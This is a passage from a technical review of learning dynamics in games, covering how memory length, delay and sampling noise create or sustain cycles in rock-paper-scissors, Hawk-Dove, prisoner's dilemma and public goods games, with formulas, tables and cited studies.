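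The formulas hold for large m and near the equilibrium. In simulations of 100 agents with m = 100, Burridge found stable oscillations at ε = 0.0005 but not at 0.0003, which is consistent with the threshold.

### Simulations with unequal payoffs

Burridge also simulated a game in which rock earns 2 for beating scissors, every other win earns 1, and the loser loses the amount the winner earns. At equilibrium, players choose paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each.

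With 100 agents and m = 100, initial oscillations died out at ε = 0.0005, but at ε = 0.001 the population kept cycling with a period of about 1,375. The threshold for this game and memory length lies between the two rates, somewhat above the value from the symmetric formula. Burridge also simulated 500 agents with three sets of payoffs at m = 20 and m = 80. In each case, εm² was a good guide to when cycles began, and unequal payoffs shifted the critical value only slightly.

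Agents that want accurate estimates are better off simply counting the moves they remember than correcting for a trend, because fitting a trend to so few moves amplifies the noise. Burridge compared counting with logistic regression, a standard statistical method that can fit such a trend. In one test, the probability of a move rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 over 20 observations. Regression was closer to the final probability on average, with an estimate of 0.33 against 0.25 for counting, but its typical error was 0.2, compared with 0.1 for counting.

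What is best for an individual agent differs from what would stabilise the population. In the simulation that kept cycling, the probability of rock never changed by more than 0.016 within 100 time units, so old information biased an agent's estimate by at most about 0.008. The random error in a sample of 100 is about 0.043, over five times as large. When averaged over 100 agents with independent samples, the random error falls to about 0.004, but the bias can still be about 0.008. An individual agent therefore gains little from removing the bias, even though the bias sustains the cycle.

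### When a long memory stops paying

Agents with longer memories should do better at a stable equilibrium, since they make fewer mistakes about the best action. Burridge let memory length evolve to see whether this advantage lasts. The population started with 199 agents who remembered 10 encounters and one who remembered 100, all with ε = 0.01, in the game where rock can win 2. At each encounter, a copy of the agent with the higher recent average payoff replaced the other with probability 0.001.

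The long-memory agent's descendants spread quickly at first. When they became numerous enough, the whole population began to cycle. Short memories then became more useful because their samples, though noisier, were more recent. Selection kept the proportions of the two types fluctuating noisily around the Hopf bifurcation, the point at which cycling begins.

Part of the explanation is that εm² is 1 for the short-memory agents and 100 for the long-memory agents, so only the short-memory type would be stable on its own.

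The result depends on the unequal payoffs. Sampling errors push an agent's strategy towards playing each action one third of the time. This is the equilibrium of the symmetric game, so errors there do not lower the agent's payoff, and long-memory agents do not spread. If the equilibrium is to play paper half the time, errors do lower the agent's payoff.

Burridge, Gao and Mao (2017), in *Delayed response in the Hawk Dove game*, found a similar pattern in a game with only two actions. They simulated 900 long-memory agents (m = 200) and 100 short-memory agents (m = 10). The long-memory agents earned more while the equilibrium was stable. Their payoffs dropped soon after cycling began, and at higher ε they earned much less than the short-memory agents. The short-memory agents also made the population slightly more stable, with cycling beginning at about ε = 0.0038, compared with a theoretical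 value of 0.0027 if all agents had m = 200.

### Why a small lag is enough in rock-paper-scissors

Hawk-Dove is much harder to destabilise than rock-paper-scissors. In a single population, agents respond to a surplus of hawks by moving straight back towards equilibrium, so old information can cause a cycle only if they keep correcting long after the imbalance has reversed. At the threshold for cycling, the average lag is about a quarter of a cycle, and one cycle takes a little under twice the memory length. In rock-paper-scissors, play already circles the equilibrium, so even a lag of 2% of a cycle can push it outwards.

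For large m, the critical ε falls as m^(−3/2) in Hawk-Dove and as m^(−2) in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a hawk that meets a dove wins 1 and two fighting hawks each lose 1/2 on average. At m = 100, the formula of Burridge and colleagues then gives a critical ε of about 0.008, more than 20 times that for symmetric rock-paper-scissors.

Other studies of two-strategy games also find that delay can cause cycles. Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty (2021), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation*, showed that mutation alone never causes oscillations in a game with two players and two strategies, although it can in rock-paper-scissors. Adding a delay can produce a stable limit cycle. In *Hopf Bifurcations in Replicator Dynamics with Distributed Delays* (2017), where delays are uncertain and can differ between interactions, the mixed equilibrium can give way to a limit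 cycle as the mean delay grows.

### Finite steps as a half-step delay

The geometric argument applies to any learner who responds to old payoffs. For replicator learners in rock-paper-scissors, *Hopf Bifurcations in Delayed Rock–Paper–Scissors Replicator Dynamics* shows that a delay can cause non-degenerate Hopf bifurcations, unlike the degenerate one in the ordinary replicator equation. With w = 1.2, l = 1 and β = 0.1, a population that would otherwise spiral into the centre becomes unstable when its payoffs are more than 0.82 updates old.

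Discrete updates act like a small delay. A learner who updates in steps uses the payoffs from the start of each step throughout that step, so the information is on average half a step old. Modeling this as a delay of half an update reproduces the exact limit of β < 0.165 for w = 1.2 and l = 1. If the payoffs also arrive one update late, the total lag is 1.5 updates and the limit falls to about 0.055.

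Fujimoto, Abe and Ariu (2025), in *Learning from Delayed Feedback in Games via Extra Prediction*, obtained the same half step in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game with two players and two actions. In their model, two learners with payoffs delayed by d rounds circle the equilibrium at a radius whose growth rate is proportional to

d + 1/2 − n

Here 1/2 is the effect of finite steps, and n is how many extra times the learners count the latest payoff as a forecast of the next. Standard "optimistic" learning uses n = 1, which makes the radius shrink without delay but grow with a delay of even one round. The proof lets strategies take any value, even ones that are not valid probabilities, but the paper's experiments gave the same result with ordinary mixed strategies.

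By the same reasoning, a longer delay requires more forgetting to keep the centre stable. In symmetric rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1, small β and no forecasting, the memory loss must exceed about β²(d + 1/2)/3 for a delay of d updates. At β = 0.1, this is 0.0017 without delay and 0.005 with a delay of one update. Without forgetting, the distance from the centre grows by about 72% per lap with the one-update delay, compared with 20% without it.

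The effect of delay can also depend on how sharply agents respond to payoffs. Park and Leonard (2023), in *Learning with Delayed Payoffs in Population Games using Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization*, simulated two populations playing a zero-sum version of rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, where agents used a running average of past payoffs. With a logit sensitivity of 10, play oscillated. With a sensitivity of about 1.7, it settled, but away from the Nash equilibrium. A flatter response therefore prevents cycling, but it moves the resting point away from the equilibrium unless the game is symmetric.

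In zero-sum games, the time average can still converge despite delay. *Optimal Learning in Games with Arbitrary Delays* (Esposito, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) gives a learning rule for which the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, even if the delays vary unpredictably. The bound on the gap grows with the largest number of rounds whose payoffs are missing at any one time.

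### Large samples without delay

In Burridge's model, a larger sample always means older information. To separate the two, suppose that agents sample current play.

Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, studied a large population of agents who revise their actions at random times. A revising agent observes the current actions of N randomly chosen opponents and switches to the best reply to that sample. As before, random errors average out across the population, and if every possible sample has a single best reply, the population follows a smooth equation whose terms are polynomials of degree at most N.

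In rock-paper-scissors with w = l, this equation makes the centre stable for every sample size. The response only rotates the population state around the centre, while the turnover of strategies pulls it inwards. A steep response therefore cannot destabilise the centre of the zero-sum game by itself.

A steep response does matter if agents update all at once. Suppose every agent draws a fresh sample of 100 current moves, then all agents simultaneously shift a fraction ε of their strategies. By the half-step argument, the information is on average half an update old, instead of 50 time units old as in Burridge's model. The critical ε is therefore about 100 times higher, at 0.037 instead of 0.00037. With exact best replies, the slope at the centre is infinite, so no step is small enough to make the centre stable. *Discretized best-response dynamics for the rock-paper-scissors game* (2017) shows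 that an equilibrium that attracts all play in continuous time repels play in discrete time, and that a ring-shaped region around the equilibrium attracts play instead.

If losses outweigh wins, sample size matters even without any delay. The response then points partly outwards, and a steeper response pushes play outwards more strongly. For samples of one or two moves, the centre is always stable because the best reply does not depend on w or l. For example, the best reply is paper to one rock, and rock to one rock and one scissors. With w = 1 and l = 1.6, the centre is stable for samples of 100 moves but not for samples of 400, so less accurate information stabilises an equilibrium that better-informed agents would leave.

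Agents may also learn by payoff sampling, in which a revising agent plays each action against several newly drawn opponents and keeps the one that earned the most. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* (2021) shows that this can stabilise Hawk-Dove's mixed state, which is unstable for two learners without memory loss. If the hawk's gain and the dove's loss are large enough, the mixed state is stable when all agents try each action the same number of times and that number is below the exact threshold of 20.

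Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics and Cooperation in the Centipede Game*, found that more trials can create a cycle in a game without cyclic dominance. In the Centipede game, two players take turns to stop the game or let it continue. Continuing lowers a player's own payoff but raises the other's. Every Nash equilibrium has the first player stop immediately. In a version with four decisions, a moderate number of trials per strategy leads to a stable mixture with substantial cooperation. With many trials, numerical results suggest that play always settles into a single cycle, which still includes significant cooperation at 200 trials. Agents with exact information would converge to the Nash equilibria, so the cycle occurs only when information is good but imperfect.

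Real populations probably contain agents with samples of different sizes. In the model of Oyama and colleagues, the population's response is then the average of the responses for each sample size, weighted by how common that size is. Small samples can dominate this average. In one of their coordination games, where players do best by choosing the same action, a population converges to one particular action from almost any starting point if at least 37% of revisions use samples of four, however large the other samples are. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) shows that mixing small and large samples can instead keep populations stably uncoordinated in coordination games.

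## How sampling noise sustains cycles around a stable equilibrium

With two learners, every sampling error affects the game, unlike in a large population. Galla (2009) worked out the consequences for symmetric rock-paper-scissors with w = l = 1.

In his main example, β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. The centre is stable because λ is well above the threshold of 0.00167. Learners who know each other's mixed strategies exactly spiral inwards, and after five turns around the centre their distance from it is only about 1% of what it was at the start. Learners who see ten of the opponent's moves between updates also move towards the centre but never settle there. Their probabilities keep rising and falling, peaking about every 108 updates.

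### The error in one batch

If the opponent plays each action with probability one third, rock has an expected payoff of zero. Its average payoff over a batch of N moves is the opponent's scissors count minus their paper count, divided by N. This average has a standard deviation of √(2/(3N)), or 0.26 at N = 10. Paper has an expected payoff of 0.25 against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two actions a quarter of the time each. Sampling errors in a batch of ten moves are therefore routinely as large as the payoff from exploiting a strong bias.

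Galla splits each action's average payoff into two parts:

observed average = uᵢ + ξᵢ/√N

The first part is the expected payoff, and the second is the sampling error, in which ξᵢ is a random number with mean zero and a size that does not depend on N. For large N, ξᵢ follows a normal distribution. At the centre, its variance is 2/3 for each action. The three errors always sum to zero, so a batch that makes paper look better than it is must make at least one other action look worse than it is.

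Galla then writes each probability as its value under exact learning plus a fluctuation proportional to 1/√N, and expands the learning rule in powers of 1/√N. The largest terms reproduce exact learning, and the terms proportional to 1/√N describe the fluctuations. Galla drops all smaller terms. Physicists use the same method for finite populations, with the number of individuals in place of the batch size.

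### A fading rotation with constant kicks

Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the deviations of X's probabilities from one third, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ those of Y. Near the centre, raising an action's score by a small amount, while the other scores fall to keep the sum at zero, raises its probability by β/3 times that amount. The probability of rock therefore changes as follows:

a₁(new) = (1 − λ)·a₁ + (β/3)(b₃ − b₂) + (β/3)·ξ₁/√N

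The first term is the part of the old deviation that remains after forgetting. The second is the response to the opponent, since rock gains when Y plays more scissors than paper. The third is a random perturbation, drawn independently for each batch. The equations for paper and scissors are the same with the indices rotated, and Y's equations have a and b swapped.

Without the kicks, each update multiplies the distance from the centre by

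ρ = √((1 − λ)² + β²/3)

and turns the learners' position by an angle θ whose tangent is β/(√3(1 − λ)). With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, ρ is 0.9917 and θ is 0.0583 radians. A full turn takes 2π/0.0583, or about 108 updates, and leaves 0.9917¹⁰⁸, or about 0.41, of the original deviation.

The kicks keep the deviation from disappearing. Let V be the variance of one probability around one third. Each update multiplies the existing variance by ρ² and adds the variance of a kick, which is (β/3)² × 2/(3N), or 2β²/(27N). In the long run the loss and the gain balance, so V = ρ²V + 2β²/(27N), which gives

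V = 2β² / (27N·(1 − (1 − λ)² − β²/3))

With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, V is 0.0447/N, so each probability has a standard deviation of 0.21/√N. At N = 10, the sampling noise in a single update moves a probability by only about 0.009, but the noise from the last hundred or so updates adds up to a typical deviation of 0.067.

| Batch size N | Standard deviation | Usual range of each probability | Average duality gap |
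|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.067 | 0.20 to 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.021 | 0.29 to 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.32 to 0.35 | 0.02 |

The usual range is one third plus or minus two standard deviations. In a game where a win has a payoff of 1, two learners with N = 10 could gain a total of 0.24 on average by switching to best replies. For exact learners with the same β and λ, this total gain would reach zero.

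The time-averaged strategy still converges to the equilibrium. By symmetry, each action's long-run frequency is one third, and the upswings and downswings of each oscillation largely cancel. After 10,000 updates with N = 10, the average strategy's typical error is only about 0.0015, although the current strategies have not moved closer to the equilibrium.

### Why the noise produces a rhythm

The learners behave like a damped pendulum that someone keeps tapping at random. After a single tap, the pendulum swings at its natural frequency and slowly comes to rest. If the taps continue, each starts a new swing before the earlier ones have died out, and the motion is the sum of these swings. The swings have the same frequency but start at different times, so the total swing grows and shrinks irregularly without ever stopping.

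Udny Yule's *On a Method of Investigating Periodicities in Disturbed Series* (1927) distinguishes errors in reading a pendulum's position, which leave its motion unchanged, from peas that boys shoot at it, which alter the motion. Sampling noise starts as a reading error but ends up altering the motion, because a learner who misreads the opponent's strategy adjusts its own, and the opponent then responds to that change.

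Random noise can sustain oscillations that would otherwise die out. McKane and Newman explained why in *Predator-prey cycles from resonant amplification of demographic stochasticity* (2005). Purely random noise contains all frequencies in equal strength, so some of it always matches the system's natural frequency, and the system amplifies that part. In the same way, random pushes can build up a large motion in a swing without being timed to it. *Resonant noise amplification in a predator-prey model with quasi-discrete generations* (2023) calls these noise-sustained oscillations quasi-cycles.

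In the model of McKane and Newman, predators and prey are born and die at random. The equations for an infinite population predict that the numbers of both species settle to constant values, but in a simulation with room for 3,200 individuals, the numbers kept cycling. Relative to the population, the cycles shrink as one over the square root of its size, but resonance makes them much larger than one would expect from this scaling alone.

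In rock-paper-scissors, sampling errors accumulate mainly because the learners forget slowly. They accumulate even if X's opponent always plays each action with probability one third. At N = 10, each of X's probabilities then has a standard deviation of 0.061, compared with 0.067 when the opponent also learns, so a learning opponent makes the fluctuations only about 10% larger at these parameters. The main difference is that X's strategy drifts irregularly against the fixed opponent but cycles when both players learn.

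#### Two learners have no fixed direction of rotation

A population always moves from rock to paper to scissors, as do two learners with identical strategies. But if learner X plays too much rock and learner Y too little, scissors becomes more profitable for X, and X's strategy moves in the opposite direction, from rock towards scissors.

The sum and difference of the players' deviations therefore rotate at the same speed in opposite directions. Sampling errors disturb both equally, so on average X's strategy circles from rock to paper to scissors as often as it circles the other way.

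When X plays too much rock, Y gradually shifts from scissors to paper. X then loses with rock and plays less of it, Y shifts back towards scissors, and X returns to rock. In the linear theory, X's excess of rock has a correlation of 0.81 with Y's excess of paper over scissors 25 updates later, a little under a quarter of a cycle. At any one moment, the two players' strategies are uncorrelated.

### The power spectrum

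Because quasi-cycles are irregular, researchers usually identify them with a power spectrum, which shows how much of a series' variance comes from oscillations at each frequency. A regular oscillation produces a narrow spike, independent random numbers produce a flat line, and a quasi-cycle produces a hump around its natural frequency.

For the two learners, the spectrum of each probability follows directly from the equations above:

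P(ω) = (β²/(27N))·[1/(1 + ρ² − 2ρ·cos(ω − θ)) + 1/(1 + ρ² − 2ρ·cos(ω + θ))]

Here ω is the frequency in radians per update, so the period is 2π/ω updates. The first fraction is largest when ω equals θ. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the peak is about 25 times as high as the spectrum at frequency zero, which represents very slow drift. Around half of the variance comes from oscillations with periods between 94 and 126 updates.

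Galla compared the theoretical spectrum with simulations at batch sizes of 1, 2, 3 and 10. The agreement was excellent as long as the batches were large enough for the expansion to apply, and in this game even small batches were enough. This is a strong test because β, λ and N determine the position, height and width of the peak, leaving the theory no adjustable parameters.

Averaging the strategies over many runs would hide the cycles, because different runs are at different points of the cycle at any given time and the peaks of some cancel the troughs of others. McKane and Newman found that the average of 500 runs was almost indistinguishable from the equations for an infinite population, which have no lasting cycles. Likewise, an average over many pairs of learners looks like convergence even if no pair converges. Averaging the spectra avoids this problem because a spectrum shows the size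 of an oscillation but not its timing.

Noise produces cycles only if deviations rotate as they return to the equilibrium, and in the prisoner's dilemma they do not. Galla used payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. At β = λ = 0.5, exact learners settle at a defection probability of about 0.77. The eigenvalues there are real, 0.59 and 0.41, so deviations fade within a few updates without rotating. Finite batches make the learners' strategies fluctuate around this point, with a standard deviation of about 0.014 at N = 10, but these fluctuations have no preferred period.

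### How the size of the cycle depends on memory and batch size

When β and λ are small, the variance is close to a simpler expression,

V ≈ β²/(27N(λ − λc))

where λc is the stability threshold, 0.00167 at β = 0.1. The closer λ is to the threshold, the longer each kick lasts and the more kicks add up. Halving the distance to the threshold doubles the variance. At the threshold itself the formula gives an infinite variance, because a kick never fades.

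The table uses β = 0.1 throughout.

| Memory loss λ | Share of a deviation left after one turn | Standard deviation at N = 10 | Standard deviation at N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 41% | 0.067 | 0.007 |
| 0.005 | 70% | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.002 | 96% | 0.33 | 0.033 |

Memory loss affects the regularity of the fluctuations as well as their size. At λ = 0.05, a deviation is almost gone before it completes a turn, so the learners wander around the centre with hardly any visible cycle. At λ = 0.002, a deviation survives for dozens of turns and the cycle looks nearly regular. The period increases only slightly, from 104 updates at λ = 0.05 to 109 at λ = 0.002, because it depends mainly on β.

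If λ is also well above the threshold, the variance depends on only two ratios:

V ≈ (1/27)·(β/N)/(λ/β)

The smooth learning equation depends only on λ/β, so when that ratio is fixed, the size of the noise depends on β/N. A learner who reacts and forgets one tenth as much per update can therefore use batches one tenth the size with about the same noise. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and N = 10, the standard deviation is 0.067 and a full cycle lasts about 1,080 rounds of the game. With β = 0.01, λ = 0.001 and N = 1, the figures are 0.061 and about 1,090 rounds. Both learners base their strategies on about the same number of past moves, and processing them in tens or one at a time makes little difference.

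The approximation requires β to be small compared with λ/β. Otherwise, the outward push from the finite steps is not negligible, and the learners may be near or below the threshold.

### Where the linear theory fails

The expansion assumes that fluctuations are small compared with the probabilities. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, this assumption fails when N is close to 1. The predicted standard deviation at N = 1 is 0.21, which would put each probability below zero about 6% of the time. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the learners' actual fluctuations must differ from the predicted ones. The predicted share of time below zero falls to 0.3% at N = 3 and to practically zero at N = 10.

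The problem at N = 1 is the size of the fluctuations, not the shape of the errors. With a single observed move, each error can take only three values, so its distribution is far from normal. But a learner's strategy depends on the errors of more than a hundred recent updates, and their sum is close to normal.

The theory also fails near the stability threshold, where even large batches produce large fluctuations. At λ = 0.002 and N = 10, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.33, which is as large as the average probability and cannot be right. To keep the standard deviation below 0.05, learners need batches of about 18 moves at λ = 0.01 but about 450 at λ = 0.002.

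Parra-Rojas, Challenger and colleagues (2014), in *Intrinsic noise and two-dimensional maps*, found that the linear theory failed in both ways in a predator-prey model that advances in discrete steps, as learners do. It missed the skewed distribution of population sizes in a system of 140 individuals but was very accurate for 1,400. Close to the Hopf bifurcation, its power spectrum differed more from simulations, even at a system size of 50,000. They also showed that in discrete-time models, the position of the spectrum's peak depends mainly on the angle θ of the eigenvalue, rather than on its imaginary part as in continuous time.

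### Telling a quasi-cycle from a limit cycle

A single run of play may not show whether the players are on a noisy limit cycle or a quasi-cycle, but increasing the sample size N can help distinguish them. As N grows, a quasi-cycle shrinks toward zero in proportion to 1/√N, whereas a limit cycle approaches a fixed, nonzero size.

The timing of quasi-cycles also becomes unpredictable much sooner than that of limit cycles. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, the correlation between the learners' earlier and later positions falls to about 41% of its initial value after one full turn and about 17% after two. The learners' current position in the cycle is therefore of little use for predicting their position a few hundred updates later, and a larger batch size does not change this. *Fluctuation-driven Turing patterns* (2010) applies the same test to animal populations. It reports that cycles in wolverine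 numbers are probably quasi-cycles, but that the lynx and hare cycles in the Hudson's Bay Company's trapping records are most likely limit cycles.

Boland, Galla and McKane (2008), in *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise*, explained the difference by splitting the noise around a limit cycle into two parts. A restoring force counteracts the part across the cycle, much as it does noise around a stable equilibrium. No such force acts along the cycle, so timing errors accumulate as in a random walk. With less noise this random walk is slower, and the oscillations stay in phase for longer.

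### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Quasi-cycles can also arise in games without cyclic dominance. Galla (2011) studied two learners who repeatedly play ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma. Before each match, each player chooses one of three strategies: always cooperate, always defect, or tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Tit-for-tat costs 0.08 per round because it is more complicated. The table shows the row player's payoff per round.

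| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2.92 | 0.83 | 2.92 |

Always defecting is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who alone switches to another strategy earns less. The game still contains most of a cycle. Always defecting does best against a cooperator, and always cooperating does slightly better than tit-for-tat against tit-for-tat because it avoids tit-for-tat's cost. The remaining step, from defection to tit-for-tat, requires that the opponent already play some tit-for-tat. If the opponent mixes only these two strategies, tit-for-tat earns more than defection when the opponent plays it more than about 10% of the time.

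Memory loss provides this initial share because it keeps every strategy in use. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, exact learners spiral into a mixture of about 31% always cooperate, 16% always defect and 52% tit-for-tat. The eigenvalues at this mixture imply that each full turn of the spiral takes about 230 updates and shrinks a deviation to 30% of its size.

In simulations with N = 10, Galla found that the learners kept cycling around this mixture. The linear theory gives a standard deviation of about 0.045 for the probability of always defecting, which is more than a quarter of its average value. The theoretical spectrum matched simulations very accurately for moderate and large batches and reasonably well at N = 10, but the theory failed at N = 1. Averaging the strategies over 100 runs removed the cycles and left the path of exact learning.

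Several changes to the learning rule did not remove the cycles:

- The players updated at different times. Each player had a 1 in N chance of updating after any match, independently of the other.
- The players followed the more general rule of experience-weighted attraction learning, with β = 1, λ = 0.2 and a third parameter set to values roughly consistent with estimates from experiments on people.
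- The players gave less weight to the payoffs of strategies they had not used. The cycles persisted at weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. When the weight was too small the cycles disappeared, and near zero the players could settle on a single strategy.

The last result limits when this mechanism applies. Players who learn mainly from their own payoffs keep reinforcing what they already do, and may never respond to the opponent in the way that makes deviations from equilibrium rotate.

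#### Noise can change the average strategy

In symmetric rock-paper-scissors, noise cannot shift the average away from one third, because the game treats all three actions alike. It can shift the average in games without this symmetry. Galla also simulated the three-strategy game at β = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, which made λ/β one tenth of its earlier value. The players mostly defected with large batches but mostly played tit-for-tat with small ones. Sampling errors therefore led them to cooperate, whereas better information would have led them to the equilibrium.

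A similar effect occurs in other kinds of learning. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma whose choices depend on what both players did in the previous round. They found that the randomness of the learning process itself makes cooperation more common.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) examines two learning agents in the Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Agents that start out defecting switch to cooperation sooner if their batches are smaller, but they can also switch back. Over the long run, they spend more of their time cooperating if cooperation is the better choice against an opponent who cooperates half the time. Noise in this game makes the agents jump between two stable states instead of cycling around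 one.

### Public goods games with more than two players

*Learning to play public good games* (Bladon and Galla, 2011) extended the theory to groups. Each player can contribute 1 to a common pot, take part without contributing, or stay out and receive 0.5. The pot is multiplied by 1.8 and shared equally among those who take part. The table shows what each choice earns in a group of three, depending on what the other two do.

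| The other two | Contribute | Defect | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both stay out | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The best reply to contributors is to defect, the best reply to defectors is to stay out, and the best reply to players who stay out is to contribute. The game thus has the same cyclic structure as rock-paper-scissors, but the three strategies are not equally common at equilibrium.

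With β = 0.1, three exact learners who started with identical strategies converged at λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.0001 they approached a limit cycle, and at λ = 10⁻⁷ the cycle ran along the edge of the strategy simplex. The change from convergence to cycling is a Hopf bifurcation. At λ = 0.005, where the equilibrium is stable, learners who sampled finite batches still showed clear quasi-cycles.

Bladon and Galla compared theory and simulation at batch sizes of 1, 10 and 100. At a batch size of 1, the theory predicted the spectrum only approximately, but it still predicted the main frequency well. They expect the batch size needed for a given accuracy to rise as the parameters approach the Hopf bifurcation.

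The calculation differs from the two-player case because the players' sampling errors are no longer independent. In a group of three, two players both observe the moves of the third. If the third happens to defect unusually often in a batch, both make the same sampling error.

Groups also have more than one natural frequency. If all n players deviate in the same way, each faces n − 1 opponents who have shifted together. If the deviations add up to zero, the others' combined shift is equal and opposite to the player's own. The first kind of deviation therefore rotates about n − 1 times as fast as the second. For two players the speeds are equal and the spectrum has one peak, but larger groups have two. This explains why the two peaks in the simulations moved further apart as the group grew from three players to five. The fluctuations also became smaller, which Bladon and Galla suggest is because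 larger groups have more possible payoffs between the lowest and the highest, so payoffs jump less from round to round.

They then placed the players on a network in which a central player interacts with several others on an outer ring. As the central player gains neighbours, it defects more often and fluctuates more, while the players on the ring stay out more often and fluctuate less. At N = 10, the theory matched the simulated spectra of both kinds of player well. The size of a player's cycle depends on how many connections its neighbours have as well as on how many it has itself.

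The quasi-cycles in most of these examples take a hundred updates or more. Bladon and Galla point out that cycles in experiments are often much faster, and cite a public goods experiment with an angular frequency of about 2, or roughly one cycle every three rounds. Their model can reach that frequency, for example with five players at β = 2 and λ = 1, where players react strongly and remember only the latest batch. Bladon and Galla don't claim that these values are realistic.

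## How sampling noise removes or blurs cycles

Sampling noise removes the closed orbits of the zero-sum game without forgetting (w = l, λ = 0), although it sustains oscillations around an equilibrium that would otherwise attract learners. The closed orbits are neutral, so when a sampling error pushes learners to another orbit, nothing brings them back. The errors accumulate and, on average, carry play towards the edge of the strategy simplex.

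### Why the neutral orbits disappear

Let Δq₁, Δq₂ and Δq₃ be the changes in a player's scores after one batch. With w = l they sum to zero, because every observed move would have given one action a win, one a loss and one a tie. The distance measure H, which exact learners conserve in the smooth equation, then changes by exactly

ΔH = 3 ln(x₁·exp(βΔq₁) + x₂·exp(βΔq₂) + x₃·exp(βΔq₃))

Two learners start at the centre, with w = l = 1, β = 0.1 and N = 1. Whatever move X observes, one of X's scores rises by 1 and another falls by 1, so H rises from 0 to 0.00999. Exact learners would stay at the centre.

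Away from the centre, a single update can raise or lower a learner's H. When both players are at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), X's H falls by 0.065 if Y plays paper, rises by 0.085 if Y plays scissors, and rises by 0.007 if Y plays rock. On average, given Y's probabilities, X's H rises by 0.0089.

On average, H(x) + H(y) rises from every pair of mixed strategies that use all three actions. The exponential function is convex, so the logarithm in the formula is at least β times x₁Δq₁ + x₂Δq₂ + x₃Δq₃. The expected value of that sum is X's expected payoff. The expected change in H(x) + H(y) is therefore at least 3β times the two players' combined payoff, which is zero in a zero-sum game. The expected change is zero only if every possible batch leaves all the scores equal, and no finite batch size guarantees that.

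For small β, the expected rise is

(3/2)β² × (variance of the expected payoffs + variance of the sampling errors)

where both variances are taken across the player's own actions. The first part comes from the finite learning steps and is there even at infinite N. The second comes from sampling and shrinks as 1/N. At the centre the first part is zero and the second is 2/(3N), which gives a rise of β²/N per player per update. At (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) with β = 0.1, the steps add 0.0005 per update and the noise adds 0.0084/N, so the two are equal at a batch size of 18. Closer to the centre the noise dominates for longer. It is the larger effect as long as the opponent's distance from the centre is below about √(2/(3N)), or 0.26 at N = 10 and 0.026 at N = 1,000.

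Smaller steps don't remove either effect, but they slow both relative to the cycle. One turn around the centre takes about 10.9/β updates, so noise adds about 10.9β/N to each player's H per turn. At β = 0.1 and N = 10, that is 0.11. H is 0.17 at (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), so learners who start at the centre get about that far in a turn and a half, on average.

The noise part explains why finite batches sped up the outward drift in the simulations by Galla described earlier.

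Similar results hold in games other than rock-paper-scissors. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) studies follow-the-regularized-leader learning with continual random shocks to the payoffs that players observe. In any game and at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, then keeps returning close to some pure strategy, though not always the same one. In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, play is recurrent without noise, but the shocks make it drift towards the boundary of the strategy space on average.

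Cauvin and colleagues also proved that noisy play can only converge to a pure Nash equilibrium. Rock-paper-scissors has none, so play never converges. It also cannot settle on two of the three actions, because a set of pure strategies attracts noisy learners only if it contains every better reply to its members, and in this game only the full set does.

Noise has a milder effect when the game itself pulls players towards the equilibrium. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) compares games like zero-sum rock-paper-scissors with strongly monotone games, such as Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce. In strongly monotone games, exact learners converge to the equilibrium and noisy ones end up spread over a region around it. Learners in rock-paper-scissors behave the same way when their memory loss is above the threshold.

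The time-averaged strategies still form an approximate equilibrium when the orbits are lost. The regret bound for multiplicative weights holds for any sequence of observed moves, and sampling errors cancel over a long history. At β = 0.1 and w = l = 1, the duality gap of the average strategies therefore ends at about 0.1 or less at every batch size, even though the current strategies move out to the edge.

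### How long learners stay near the centre

Realpe-Gomez and colleagues measured how quickly noise moves learners away from the centre. They started both players with probability one third on every action, set β = 0.1, and counted updates until the six probabilities, taken together, were 0.1 away from their equilibrium values. They repeated this at different batch sizes, averaging over 100 runs. The result depends on whether the memory loss is above or below the stability threshold, λ = 0.00167.

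The neutral case, at the threshold itself, is the easiest to calculate. A deviation neither grows nor shrinks there, so the learners' position is a random walk. Each update adds 4β²/(9N) to the expected squared distance from the centre. The average time to reach a distance R is therefore

T ≈ (9/4)·(R/β)²·N

or about 2.25N updates in this experiment. The simulated times grew as N to the power 0.98, very close to the predicted straight line.

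Below the threshold, noise only has to start the movement, because the outward spiral then carries it on. More accurate sampling delays the start but not the spiral, and the escape time grows more slowly than N. Above the threshold, learners have to be pushed out against a steady pull, which takes an unlikely run of sampling errors in the same direction. The escape time then grows faster than N. Solving the linear theory for all three cases gives these approximate averages:

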